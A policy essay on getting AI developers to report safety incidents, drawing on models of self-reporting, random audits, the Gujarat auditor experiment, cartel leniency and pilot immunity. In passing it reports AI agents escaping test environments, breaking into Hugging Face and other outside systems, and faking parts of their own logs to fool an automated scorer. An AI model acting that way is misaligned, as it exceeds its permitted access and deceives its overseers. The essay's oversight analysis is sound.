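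Higher sanctions also make hiding an incident more valuable. Halving the discovery probability saves the developer 6 when *S* is 100 and 10 when it is 180, before the cost of hiding. A rule-maker should therefore put more effort into sources of discovery that the developer can't influence, such as victims' logs and checks by outsiders, than into raising fines.

### Whether the authority will keep looking

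Kaplow and Shavell assume that the authority keeps checking developers that report nothing at the rate it promised. But if every developer that has an incident reports it, checks on the others will find nothing. An authority with a tight budget will then be tempted to stop checking, and developers that expect it to stop have no reason to report. Heiko Gerlach's *Self-Reporting, Investigation, and Evidentiary Standards* (2013) examines the authority's incentives and how much proof a sanction should require.

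Suppose a check costs the authority 2 units and uncovering a concealed incident is worth 40 to it. Checking is worthwhile only while at least 5% of silent developers are hiding an incident. If the authority decides each year whether to check, complete honesty can't last, because the authority would have no reason to check once every developer was honest. A legislature could avoid this by fixing the number of checks in law and funding them separately, so that a run of checks that find nothing doesn't lead to cuts.

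The standard of proof also affects the calculation. Suppose the authority would discover 10% of concealed incidents but could prove only half of those well enough to impose a sanction. The illustrative developer's expected sanction falls from 10 to 5. Its expected collateral cost stays at 2, because customers can leave without waiting for proof. The total expected cost of staying silent therefore falls from 12 to 7. A lower standard of proof would raise that cost, at the risk of punishing developers that had done nothing wrong.

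### How well the model fits AI developers

Kaplow and Shavell note that some offenders don't know they have anything to report, such as a firm unaware that one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance. Anthropic was in that position with its fourth incident.

A badly written reporting rule could discourage developers from looking for incidents. If the law punishes only deliberate concealment, the illustrative developer that never searches its logs risks only the collateral cost, an average loss of 2 (10% of 20). If it searches and finds an incident, it must either report it and lose 20 or hide it and risk an average loss of 12. The rule should therefore require developers to search, or treat them as knowing what a reasonable search would have found.

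The model also treats the company as a single person. Polinsky and Shavell point out that it often makes no difference whether a fine falls on the firm or the employee, because the two can divide it by contract. But a contract can shift only money, and only as much as the employee can pay. An engineer whose mistake let an agent out of its test environment may fear losing her job. A discount on the company's fine doesn't help her, so she may decide not to tell her manager. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that employers can use the same approach with their staff, by treating those who admit a mistake more favourably than those whose mistakes the employer discovers.

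Employees can also make concealment riskier. If ten employees know about an incident and each independently has a 2% chance of telling an outsider, the chance of discovery through them alone is 18%. In the illustrative case, that would be just enough for a full amnesty to work.

Developers and authorities may disagree about how serious an incident was. Kaplow and Shavell's second model has several offences of different severity, so an offender can confess to a lesser one. Suppose that *r* is 10 for a grave incident and 2 for a minor one, and that a developer caught lying pays 100 in total. The authority then has to check 10% of silent developers and about 8% of those that report minor incidents, but none that report grave ones. A developer that reports a grave incident as minor would pay 2 at once and face an 8.2% chance of paying another 98. Its expected payment is about 10, the same as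 if it had reported truthfully, so it gains nothing by lying. An authority should therefore examine reports of minor incidents almost as often as it checks developers that report nothing.

The model assumes that a check reveals an incident's true severity, but even an honest AI developer may misjudge it. Anthropic first described its incidents as mainly operational failures, then withdrew that description after running experiments. If the authority had treated the first version as a lie, the company would have had less reason to publish the correction. It seems better to penalise false statements about what happened but let developers revise their explanations of why it happened.

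Finally, some incidents are much easier to hide than others, and the developer usually knows which. With a full amnesty, the illustrative developer reports any incident that it thinks outsiders have at least a one in six chance of discovering, and hides the rest. So the authority hears mainly about incidents it had a fair chance of finding anyway. A register of self-reports will probably overrepresent attacks on other companies relative to incidents inside the developer's own systems. The reporting rate is therefore a poor measure of how often incidents happen.

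Anthropic's disclosures in July don't fit the model well. The two victims it could reach had noticed nothing, so the chance of discovery looked low, yet the company published. Perhaps it valued candour for its own sake, or expected a better reputation to offset some of what it lost by disclosing. The attack on Hugging Face had also just made people look harder for similar cases, which would have raised the chance of discovery. We can't tell from one company's conduct which of these reasons mattered most.

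### Reporting duties and their deadlines

A legal duty to report usually carries no fine for the incident itself, so *r* is zero and *S* is the penalty for failing to report. If the duty doesn't cover an incident, *S* is also zero. The developer then faces a certain collateral cost if it reports and only a possible one if it doesn't, so it is financially better off keeping quiet. The definition of a reportable incident therefore matters at least as much as the deadline.

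| Rules | In force | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
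| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025, for developers that sign it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

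The deadlines in California and New York start at different points. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to the State Senate's text of the RAISE Act. Because reasonable belief is enough, it is harder for a developer to gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the final amendments, which brought New York's law closer to California's. Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

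California asks for only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model in the first report. This is too little for an investigation, but a developer can supply it before understanding the cause and amend the report later. Members of the public can file reports too, so victims and employees can report an incident without going through the developer.

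The law also limits the collateral harm from reporting. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* offers a confidential way to submit them. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary. But the Office and the state attorney general can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, federal bodies and other state agencies, so a cautious developer will still allow for a possible leak.

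The European code is stricter about following up. Signatories have to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

### Did the duties cover the incidents of summer 2026?

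California's SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident, which Counsel Stack also lists. Two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or is physically injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly analysis of the bill puts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

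The Hugging Face attack injured nobody. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local adds that the law also didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or an earlier one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

It is less obvious that the attack fell outside the deception category. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to deception, and only in tests meant to bring it out, according to a footnote in METR's *Frontier AI regulations*. KQED says the exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but ExploitGym was meant to test hacking, and some of the agents faked parts of their own logs. Snow gave his answer five days before the visit on which Wijk and colleagues learned about the faking.

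OpenAI would still have had two good counterarguments. Its agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, which may not count as monitoring, and the law also requires the deception to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI might well have won, but the state had reason to ask for a report once the logs became public.

New York's law was not yet in force. In Europe, the code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches seems to apply to the Hugging Face attack. For OpenAI, the five days would have started when it learned its models were involved. But the dispute over the Act's research exemption affects this duty too. Published accounts of the Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention a serious-incident report, so it is unclear whether either company filed one. OpenAI did tell Bloomberg, whose report KQED cites, that it had been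 in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities.

Several of those involved now want a broader duty to report incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He has an interest in saying so, since the governor vetoed that bill and Wiener is now running for Congress. OpenAI has less obvious reason to want a stronger law, but it asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al. 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, also says that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

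The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. That is a fair objection, but a narrower rule could meet it by requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to a system outside the developer's control, including during a test. This rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and all four of Anthropic's incidents, but not ordinary break-ins by human hackers.

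It would have covered the message board that OpenAI's agents were using in May only if the trigger also included unauthorised access to the developer's own systems. Incidents inside those systems are the easiest to hide, because no victim outside the company has a log. They may also be the most useful to report, since an early report from OpenAI might have led someone to ask questions before its agents reached Hugging Face.

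## How often to audit and who should choose the auditor

A regulator will probably learn of an incident hidden inside a developer's systems only from an employee or an audit, in which an outside team searches the developer's records for unreported incidents. Audits are expensive, and few people can do them well. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how few audits are enough to keep people honest, and a field experiment in India tested what happens when companies no longer choose their own auditors.

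### Why a regulator need not check every report

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers an investor who can't see how much a firm's project earned without paying for an audit. If the investor has to follow a fixed rule for when to audit, the best contract sets a flat repayment. The investor audits only when the firm says it can't pay that amount, and then accepts a smaller sum. A firm that did well gains nothing by claiming it can't pay, because the claim triggers an audit. Ordinary debt works in much the same way, with bankruptcy as the audit.

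Under Townsend's fixed rule, the investor checks only the claim that a dishonest firm would want to make. For an AI developer, that claim is "nothing happened". Unlike bankruptcy, this is also likely to be the most common report, so a regulator following the rule would audit almost everyone. Random audits avoid this, and Townsend showed that they can do better than a fixed rule. In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) worked out the best random scheme for an authority collecting money from people whose wealth it doesn't know. The authority audits people less often the more wealth they report, and gives rebates after audits. In 1989, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png extended the case for random audits and rewards to people who dislike risk.

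Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, give a simple condition for truthful reporting, using claims for welfare benefits as an example. Their audits always expose a lie. Allowing for audits that sometimes miss, the condition becomes:

*a* × *d* × *L* ≥ *G*

Here *a* is the chance of an audit, *d* is the chance that an audit finds the hidden incident, *L* is what the developer loses if the audit finds it, and *G* is what the developer gains by lying if nobody finds out. In the illustrative case with a full amnesty, *G* is 20, the collateral cost that the developer avoids by staying silent. *L* is 120, the sanction plus the same collateral cost. So *a* × *d* must be at least one in six, the threshold from the previous section.

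The gain from lying, *G*, is largest when a developer with a grave incident reports nothing. It is smaller when the developer admits to a minor incident, and there is nothing to gain by falsely claiming the worst. The chance of an audit should therefore be highest for developers that report nothing and fall as the reported severity rises. Das and colleagues also assume that people who would do equally well by lying or telling the truth will do whatever hurts the authority most. A cautious regulator should make the same assumption and audit slightly more often than the minimum.

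Rewards can lower that minimum. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) shows that an authority should first offer refunds to people whose honesty an audit has confirmed, and refund people it hasn't audited only once those rewards have reached their limit. Refunds without an audit also attract liars. Suppose the regulator audits half of all incident reports and gives developers whose reports prove complete a benefit worth 8, such as a refund of their audit fees. Reporting then costs the illustrative developer 16 on average instead of 20, and the threshold falls from 17% to 13%.

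### What two audits a year can achieve

Suppose there are twenty developers and the regulator can afford two deep audits a year. Each developer then has a 10% chance of being audited in a given year. If an audit finds a hidden incident half the time, the chance of discovering it through audits alone is 5%. To raise that chance to one in six, the regulator has to audit a third of the developers each year, or about seven.

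Polinsky, in *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe*, finds that the fine for misreporting one's wealth should equal the fine for the underlying offence divided by the probability of an audit. By the same logic, a regulator with only two audits would have to rely heavily on penalties. At a 5% probability of discovery, the illustrative developer would report only if its loss from exposure were at least 400 (20 divided by 0.05), more than three times the current 120.

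Other changes would reduce the number of audits needed:

| Illustrative situation | Audits a year needed to reach one in six |
|---|---|
| Twenty developers, audits find half of hidden incidents | 7 |
| The same, but audits find 80% | 5 |
| Audits find half, and other routes independently find 10% | 3 |
| Audits find half, but the regulator covers only the five leading developers | 2 |

The third row shows that without informants and victims' logs, a regulator would need more than twice as many audits.

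An audit can also look back over several years. If the regulator draws two developers by lot every year and each audit covers all the earlier years, the chance of finding a given incident within four years is about 19%. This works only if the records survive and audited developers go back into the next year's draw, since otherwise they would know they were safe for a while. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes an earlier tax experiment that supports looking back. When detection led to audits of later years, people could cheat until an audit exposed them and then report honestly for the next two rounds. More people complied when detection led to audits of earlier years, which they couldn't avoid this way. The paper notes that pollution inspectors usually can't look back, because nobody can measure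 last year's emissions today. An auditor of AI systems can look back if the developer has kept its logs.

Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study an authority that can check only some of the people who ask it for a share of something. The authority does best by combining targeted random audits with changes to the shares that give people less reason to lie. An AI regulator could apply this by not rewarding developers for good news it has not verified. If developers with no reported incidents got faster approval for their next model, *G* would rise, and so would the number of audits needed.

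### Auditing past offenders more often

In 1988 Winston Harrington tried to explain why many firms obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In his model, as Cason and Gangadharan set it out, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It inspects firms in good standing rarely and fines them lightly. It moves any firm it catches breaking the rules into a strict group with frequent inspections and heavier fines. A firm can leave the strict group only after an inspection finds it complying, and even then only with some probability.

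The prospect of leaving a strictly inspected group can make a firm comply when the fine alone would not. In one of Cason and Gangadharan's set-ups, complying costs 200 a round. The regulator inspects half of the strict group and fines violators 300, so cheating costs only 150 on average. But a firm that complies and is inspected has a 90% chance of returning to good standing, where the expected fine for cheating is only 10 a round. The firm therefore does better in the long run by complying until it leaves the strict group.

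Cason and Gangadharan tested this on 114 students. In their set-up, the model predicts that nobody will comply while in good standing and everybody will comply in the strict group. The actual rates were 11% and 63%, so the students responded in the predicted direction but much less sharply. Cason and Gangadharan also cite two field studies consistent with the model. In one, American paper mills caught in a violation faced more frequent inspections for three to six months. In the other, inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites slightly deterred later violations.

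An AI regulator could treat developers it has caught withholding incidents in the same way. With two audits a year, a 5% discovery probability and no change in the sanction, the illustrative developer would report its first incident only if a spell in the strict group cost it 280, nearly three times the official sanction. Auditing one developer in the strict group every year would also leave only one audit for the other nineteen, reducing their discovery probability to under 3%.

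The scheme has another weakness when incidents are dangerous. Harrington's regulator wants to reach a target rate of compliance as cheaply as possible, so it can tolerate firms that cheat while in good standing and comply only after it catches them. If the first incident a developer conceals is a warning of something much worse, honest reporting after the developer is caught may come too late to prevent it.

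The model also assumes that firms are identical and that the regulator knows what compliance costs them. Raymond (1999) showed in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* that the result doesn't necessarily hold without those assumptions, and AI developers differ widely in what disclosure would cost them. Cason and Gangadharan point out that if a regulator has a group that firms can never leave, and inspectors sometimes wrongly accuse honest firms, every firm eventually ends up in that group. Developers should therefore always have a way back to good standing. But one audit that finds nothing is weak grounds for letting a developer out, because the developer may have had no incident that year, or the auditors may have missed one.

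### When there are only a few developers

These models fit tax authorities better than a regulator with five frontier developers. Das and colleagues assume so many people that one person's report doesn't change the overall pattern. Partly for that reason, the authority in their model gains nothing by waiting to see the reports before deciding how often to audit. With only five developers, the regulator can learn something about each one from the others' reports. If four developers disclose that agents have escaped from tests and the fifth, which runs similar tests, reports nothing, the regulator should probably audit the fifth.

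Honest reporting on average is also less reassuring in a small group. A tax authority can tolerate some cheating because each cheat costs it little, but one concealed loss of control at a leading AI developer could do more harm than all the incidents that the others report. Developers in a small industry also hear quickly about each other's audits. If the regulator has used up its audits for the year by June, the remaining developers may realise that they won't be audited until January.

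Keeping evaluators at each company continuously avoids much of this. Polinsky finds that the best audit probability rises as audits get cheaper, and reaches 100% if they are cheap enough. An evaluator who stays at a company has to learn its systems only once, so each further check costs less. With five developers, a permanent team at each is realistic. Each team would still have to sample, but it would randomly select test runs, weeks and staff rather than companies.

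We don't know whether embedded evaluators find more hidden incidents than occasional audits do, because nobody has published a comparison. The fifteen smaller developers would still need a lottery, because a permanent team at each would cost too much. A team that spends all year inside one company may grow close to it, so it matters even more who can appoint and remove the team.

### The Gujarat experiment

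The best evidence on who should choose the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which visits three times and measures air and water pollution. The plants chose these firms themselves and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so the low fees suggest that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

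Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half, chosen at random, under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
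2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

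Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of those plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

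Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come merely from more honest firms joining the scheme. Some misreporting remained. For particles, 39% of the auditors' readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

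Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

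The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report would have had serious consequences. Better audits of AI developers may likewise change little if nothing happens to a developer that fails one.

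Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, although that comparison wasn't randomised. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because an auditor whose work wasn't back-checked could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe, and auditors chosen by the plants would still win business by being known as lenient. They estimate that the scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but call both figures tentative. They also warn that back-checkers and auditors might start to collude if the scheme ran longer than two years.

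### Choosing whom to audit

A lottery was much less effective for choosing which plants to inspect. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the same team and a state regulator doubled the rate of official inspections at a randomly selected group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's inspectors had been targeting the plants they suspected most. Half of all plants got less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to pollute most could get ten. In the team's simulations, the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

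A regulator should assign auditors at random, since companies would otherwise pick lenient ones, but it should aim most audits at the developers it suspects. Grounds for suspicion might include a complaint from another company, a past failure to report, or a new model with strong hacking skills. But an AI regulator probably has less information than Gujarat's, which was still poorly informed despite years of inspection records, according to Duflo and colleagues. The AI regulator should therefore keep some audits random so that no developer feels completely safe. With seven audits and twenty developers, it could audit the five likeliest offenders and pick two of the other fifteen at random, giving each of those fifteen a 13% chance of an audit. That chance is too low to deter concealment by itself, but over several years the random audits would give a rough idea of how much the targeted ones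 miss.

### Appointing and paying AI evaluators

Outside evaluations of AI companies have so far changed who pays the evaluator, but unlike in Gujarat, the company still chooses the evaluator and can dismiss it.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, by lot | A central fund | Not the plant |
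| OpenAI investigation, 2026 | OpenAI, by invitation | METR, with free computing from OpenAI | OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | METR | Anthropic, by withdrawing access |

METR avoids one serious problem by refusing fees. A Gujarat plant could make an auditor's fee depend on the result, but OpenAI had no fee to withhold from Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI did supply computing credits, but these were used to analyse the evidence and could not pay anyone's salary, so they are much less like a bribe than a consultancy contract of the same value would be.

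Investigators who receive free credits still depend on the developer, which can make their analysis slower or shallower by giving them less computing. Working unpaid also does not remove the pressure to stay welcome that Wijk and colleagues acknowledged, because the developer still chooses whom to invite back.

If auditors work unpaid, the number of audits also depends on donors. Seven jobs the size of METR's work inside Anthropic would take a little under four years of one person's time. The AI industry can easily afford that, but a regulator can't plan audits around donations. And if only charities with wealthy supporters can afford to do audits, there will be few evaluators to choose from.

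A regulator could adopt most of the Gujarat package. Developers would pay a levy into a fund that the regulator controls. For each audit, the regulator would draw an evaluator by lot from an approved list, after excluding any that have close ties to the developer or recent contracts with it. The fund would pay a fixed fee that covers the whole job, including computing. If the evidence can't leave the developer's premises, the law could require the developer to supply a set amount of computing at the fund's expense. Only the regulator could dismiss the evaluator.

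The lottery would be weaker than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate frontier AI systems, and excluding those with ties to a developer might leave one or two. Duflo and colleagues suggest that having few auditors can encourage honesty, since each has a valuable reputation to protect, but that recent American experience shows this isn't enough without oversight.

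Back-checks are harder too, because two competent teams may reasonably disagree about why an AI agent misbehaved, whereas a second team can simply measure the same chimney again. The teams should agree more often on whether an incident happened, so back-checks should start with that question. Planted incidents, which can test a company's search of its own records, can also test an evaluator. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor notices. Part of an evaluator's pay could depend on the result. The test should include harmless events that look suspicious, or evaluators would do best by reporting everything as an incident.

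### Whether rotation wastes expertise

If auditors are assigned by lot, each new team has to learn the company from scratch, which is a serious drawback in AI. After two visits to OpenAI, Wijk's team still misunderstood a term that appeared throughout the agents' messages. If evaluators changed every year, they might leave just as they were beginning to ask good questions, and developers would have to keep explaining their systems to newcomers.

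Duflo and colleagues accept the point for complex work such as financial auditing, and suggest assignments of more than a year. Their reform doesn't depend on frequent rotation. Gujarat's old rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the reports were still badly wrong because the plant also chose the next firm. The new rules no longer let the plant choose. A regulator could therefore appoint an evaluator for, for example, three years and replace a third of the team each year, so that newcomers learn from colleagues who already know the company.

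Long appointments could still make evaluators too sympathetic. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In their own experiment, however, the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. An evaluator who works in a developer's office for three years will form much closer ties, and the experiment can't show whether good incentives would outweigh them. Back-checks by a team that works outside the company would therefore matter more for embedded evaluators than they did in Gujarat.

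## Leniency for developers and protection for informants

An auditor can search a developer's records for weeks and miss an incident that a dozen of its engineers know about. Authorities can draw on that knowledge by offering the company leniency if it comes forward and by protecting or paying informants, meaning people with inside knowledge who report without the company's permission. Each method makes the other work better, because a company that expects an informant to report an incident has more reason to report it first.

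### What leniency can buy

What an authority gains by reducing a sanction depends on what it already knows. If nobody outside the developer has noticed the incident, leniency can lead the developer to report it first, which justifies a large reduction. If a victim has already complained, the authority needs cooperation instead, such as full logs and access to staff, and should offer a smaller reduction. If several companies took part, leniency for one can secure testimony against the others.

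Most AI incidents involve a single developer, but a second company often knows what happened. It may be a testing contractor, a cloud host or the business whose systems the agent was using. An authority can then borrow from the law on cartels, which are groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices.

### The race to confess

Suppose a developer and its testing contractor are both hiding an incident. In this illustrative case, each faces a sanction of 100, a collateral cost of 20 and a 10% chance of discovery if both stay silent. The authority offers a full amnesty to whichever reports first and nothing to the other. If both rush to report, each has an even chance of winning. The developer's expected losses are:

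| | Contractor stays silent | Contractor reports |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stays silent | 12 | 120 |
| Developer reports | 20 | 70 |

The developer prefers to stay silent if it fully trusts the contractor to do the same. But if it thinks there is at least a 14% chance that the contractor will report, it does better to report too. The contractor makes the same calculation about the developer, so a little distrust on either side can end the concealment.

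Distrust can lead a developer to report an incident even when the authority has no other way to find it. With a discovery probability of zero, the developer would report if it saw a 29% chance of betrayal. If the sanction were raised to 500, a 7% chance would be enough. Le Coq and Spagnolo found a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment on cartels. When the first to report received immunity, high fines strongly deterred collusion even if the players faced no risk of outside detection. Without leniency, the probability of detection mattered more. In earlier theoretical work, Spagnolo argued for also paying the first to report out of the others' fines.

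Leniency can also backfire. Motta and Polo (1999) point out in *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution* that reduced fines give companies a reason to report their cartel but also make price-fixing cheaper, so they may encourage cartels that full fines would have deterred. In one strategy that Motta and Polo (2003) analyse, a cartel plans for every member to confess as soon as an investigation opens and return to price-fixing when it closes. Limiting the amnesty to one company makes this plan expensive, because the others pay full fines.

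In August 1993, the US Justice Department made amnesty automatic for the first company to report a cartel that the department wasn't already investigating. Under the old policy, officials decided whether to grant amnesty, and about one company a year applied. By 2005 the department was receiving roughly two applications a month.

More confessions could simply mean that there are more cartels. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, therefore worked out how discoveries should change over time. If leniency improves detection, discoveries jump at once, because the authority starts finding cartels that already exist. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries later fall below their original level. Miller found both changes in twenty years of American cartel charges. He estimated that the detection rate rose by roughly 60% and that the rate at which cartels form fell by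 roughly the same percentage.

Miller could observe only cartels that the authorities caught, so he inferred the rest from a model, and other changes in enforcement during the 1990s could have affected the result. Brenner found no sign that Europe's first leniency programme, from 1996, made collusion harder. But that programme gave companies less certainty than the American one, and his data ended too soon to judge the improved version of 2002. The evidence for leniency is decent but mixed, and it suggests that automatic leniency works better than leniency granted at officials' discretion.

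An AI regulator that introduces leniency should expect a similar jump in reports and shouldn't treat the jump alone as a sign that AI systems have become more dangerous.

### How informants put pressure on a single developer

A developer that hides an incident alone has no accomplice who might reveal it, but employees, contractors or victims might.

Suppose one of them has a 10% chance of independently revealing the illustrative incident. The chance that it stays hidden is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the probability of discovery rises from 10% to 19%. A developer that stays silent now loses 19% of 120, or 22.8, on average. It still loses 20 if it reports under a full amnesty, so it reports, and it would do so even if the authority charged it up to 2.8.

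| Chance that an informant talks | Discovery probability | Expected cost of silence | Largest sanction on a developer that reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 12 | No report, even at zero |
| 10% | 19% | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 28% | 33.6 | 13.6 |
| 30% | 37% | 44.4 | 24.4 |

Neither measure would have worked alone. The developer keeps quiet without informants, even under a full amnesty. If there are informants but no leniency, it would lose 120 by reporting, so it still keeps quiet and risks being caught.

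The developer could respond by telling fewer people about the incident. If each employee who knows has a 2% chance of talking, a full amnesty makes disclosure better for the developer than hiding the incident only if at least four employees know. If legal protection raised each employee's chance of talking to 4%, two would be enough. Rules that spread knowledge inside the company also help, because they increase the number of people who could talk. California, for instance, requires large developers to share reports from their internal safety channel with officers and directors every quarter.

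### Self-reporting to the US Environmental Protection Agency

Environmental law offers a closer parallel to the case of a lone AI developer than cartel law does, because usually only one company knows about the violation and it has no partner who could report it. NMFRC's *Looking for Trouble?* describes the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 Audit Policy as a formal statement of incentives and conditions rather than a law. A company can avoid the whole punitive part of the fine if it finds a violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. It still has to pay back any money it saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations and violations that caused serious actual harm.

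Short and Toffel found in an earlier study that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement, which fits the theory. Another comparison found no such link with inspections or enforcement, but found that large companies used the policy more than small ones.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators, meanwhile, treated a self-report as a sign of a well-run company and shifted their attention elsewhere. In a 2008 version of the work, which split the facilities by past record, those with clean records later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the study found no evidence of this improvement at facilities with worse records.

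These companies chose to take part, and some may have been about to improve anyway. Inspectors who visit less often also find fewer violations, so the drop in pollution events is more persuasive than the compliance figures. The 2008 result suggests that an AI regulator should not relax scrutiny of a developer with a bad record just because it has started to report.

### Immunity for pilots

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

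The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a scheme for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it put NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, in charge of the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System has received roughly two million reports. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports, and the FAA may not use them in enforcement.

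If the FAA learns of the violation another way, a pilot who filed a report can still avoid a fine or suspension. To qualify:

- the violation must have been inadvertent;
- it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot must have filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

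Pilots get protection from punishment for an honest mistake, but the FAA can still record that they broke the rule.

Nobody can say how many accidents NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has prevented, because aviation safety has improved for many reasons since the system began in 1976. Its reports are voluntary, so they don't show how often mistakes happen, and investigators can't ask follow-up questions once NASA has removed the names. Removing names would protect sources less well in AI because there are so few frontier developers.

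The immunity is mainly for individuals. That would suit AI, because reducing a developer's fine doesn't protect an engineer who fears for her job. The closest American proposal so far covers only the military. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a House of Representatives plan to track AI incidents in the Defense Department, with "protected disclosures" but few details of how the protection would work.

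### Whistleblower rules for AI companies

AI companies have used contracts and share ownership to discourage staff from speaking out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that the law had offered him little protection. Most whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, and many dangerous things an AI developer might do are not yet illegal.

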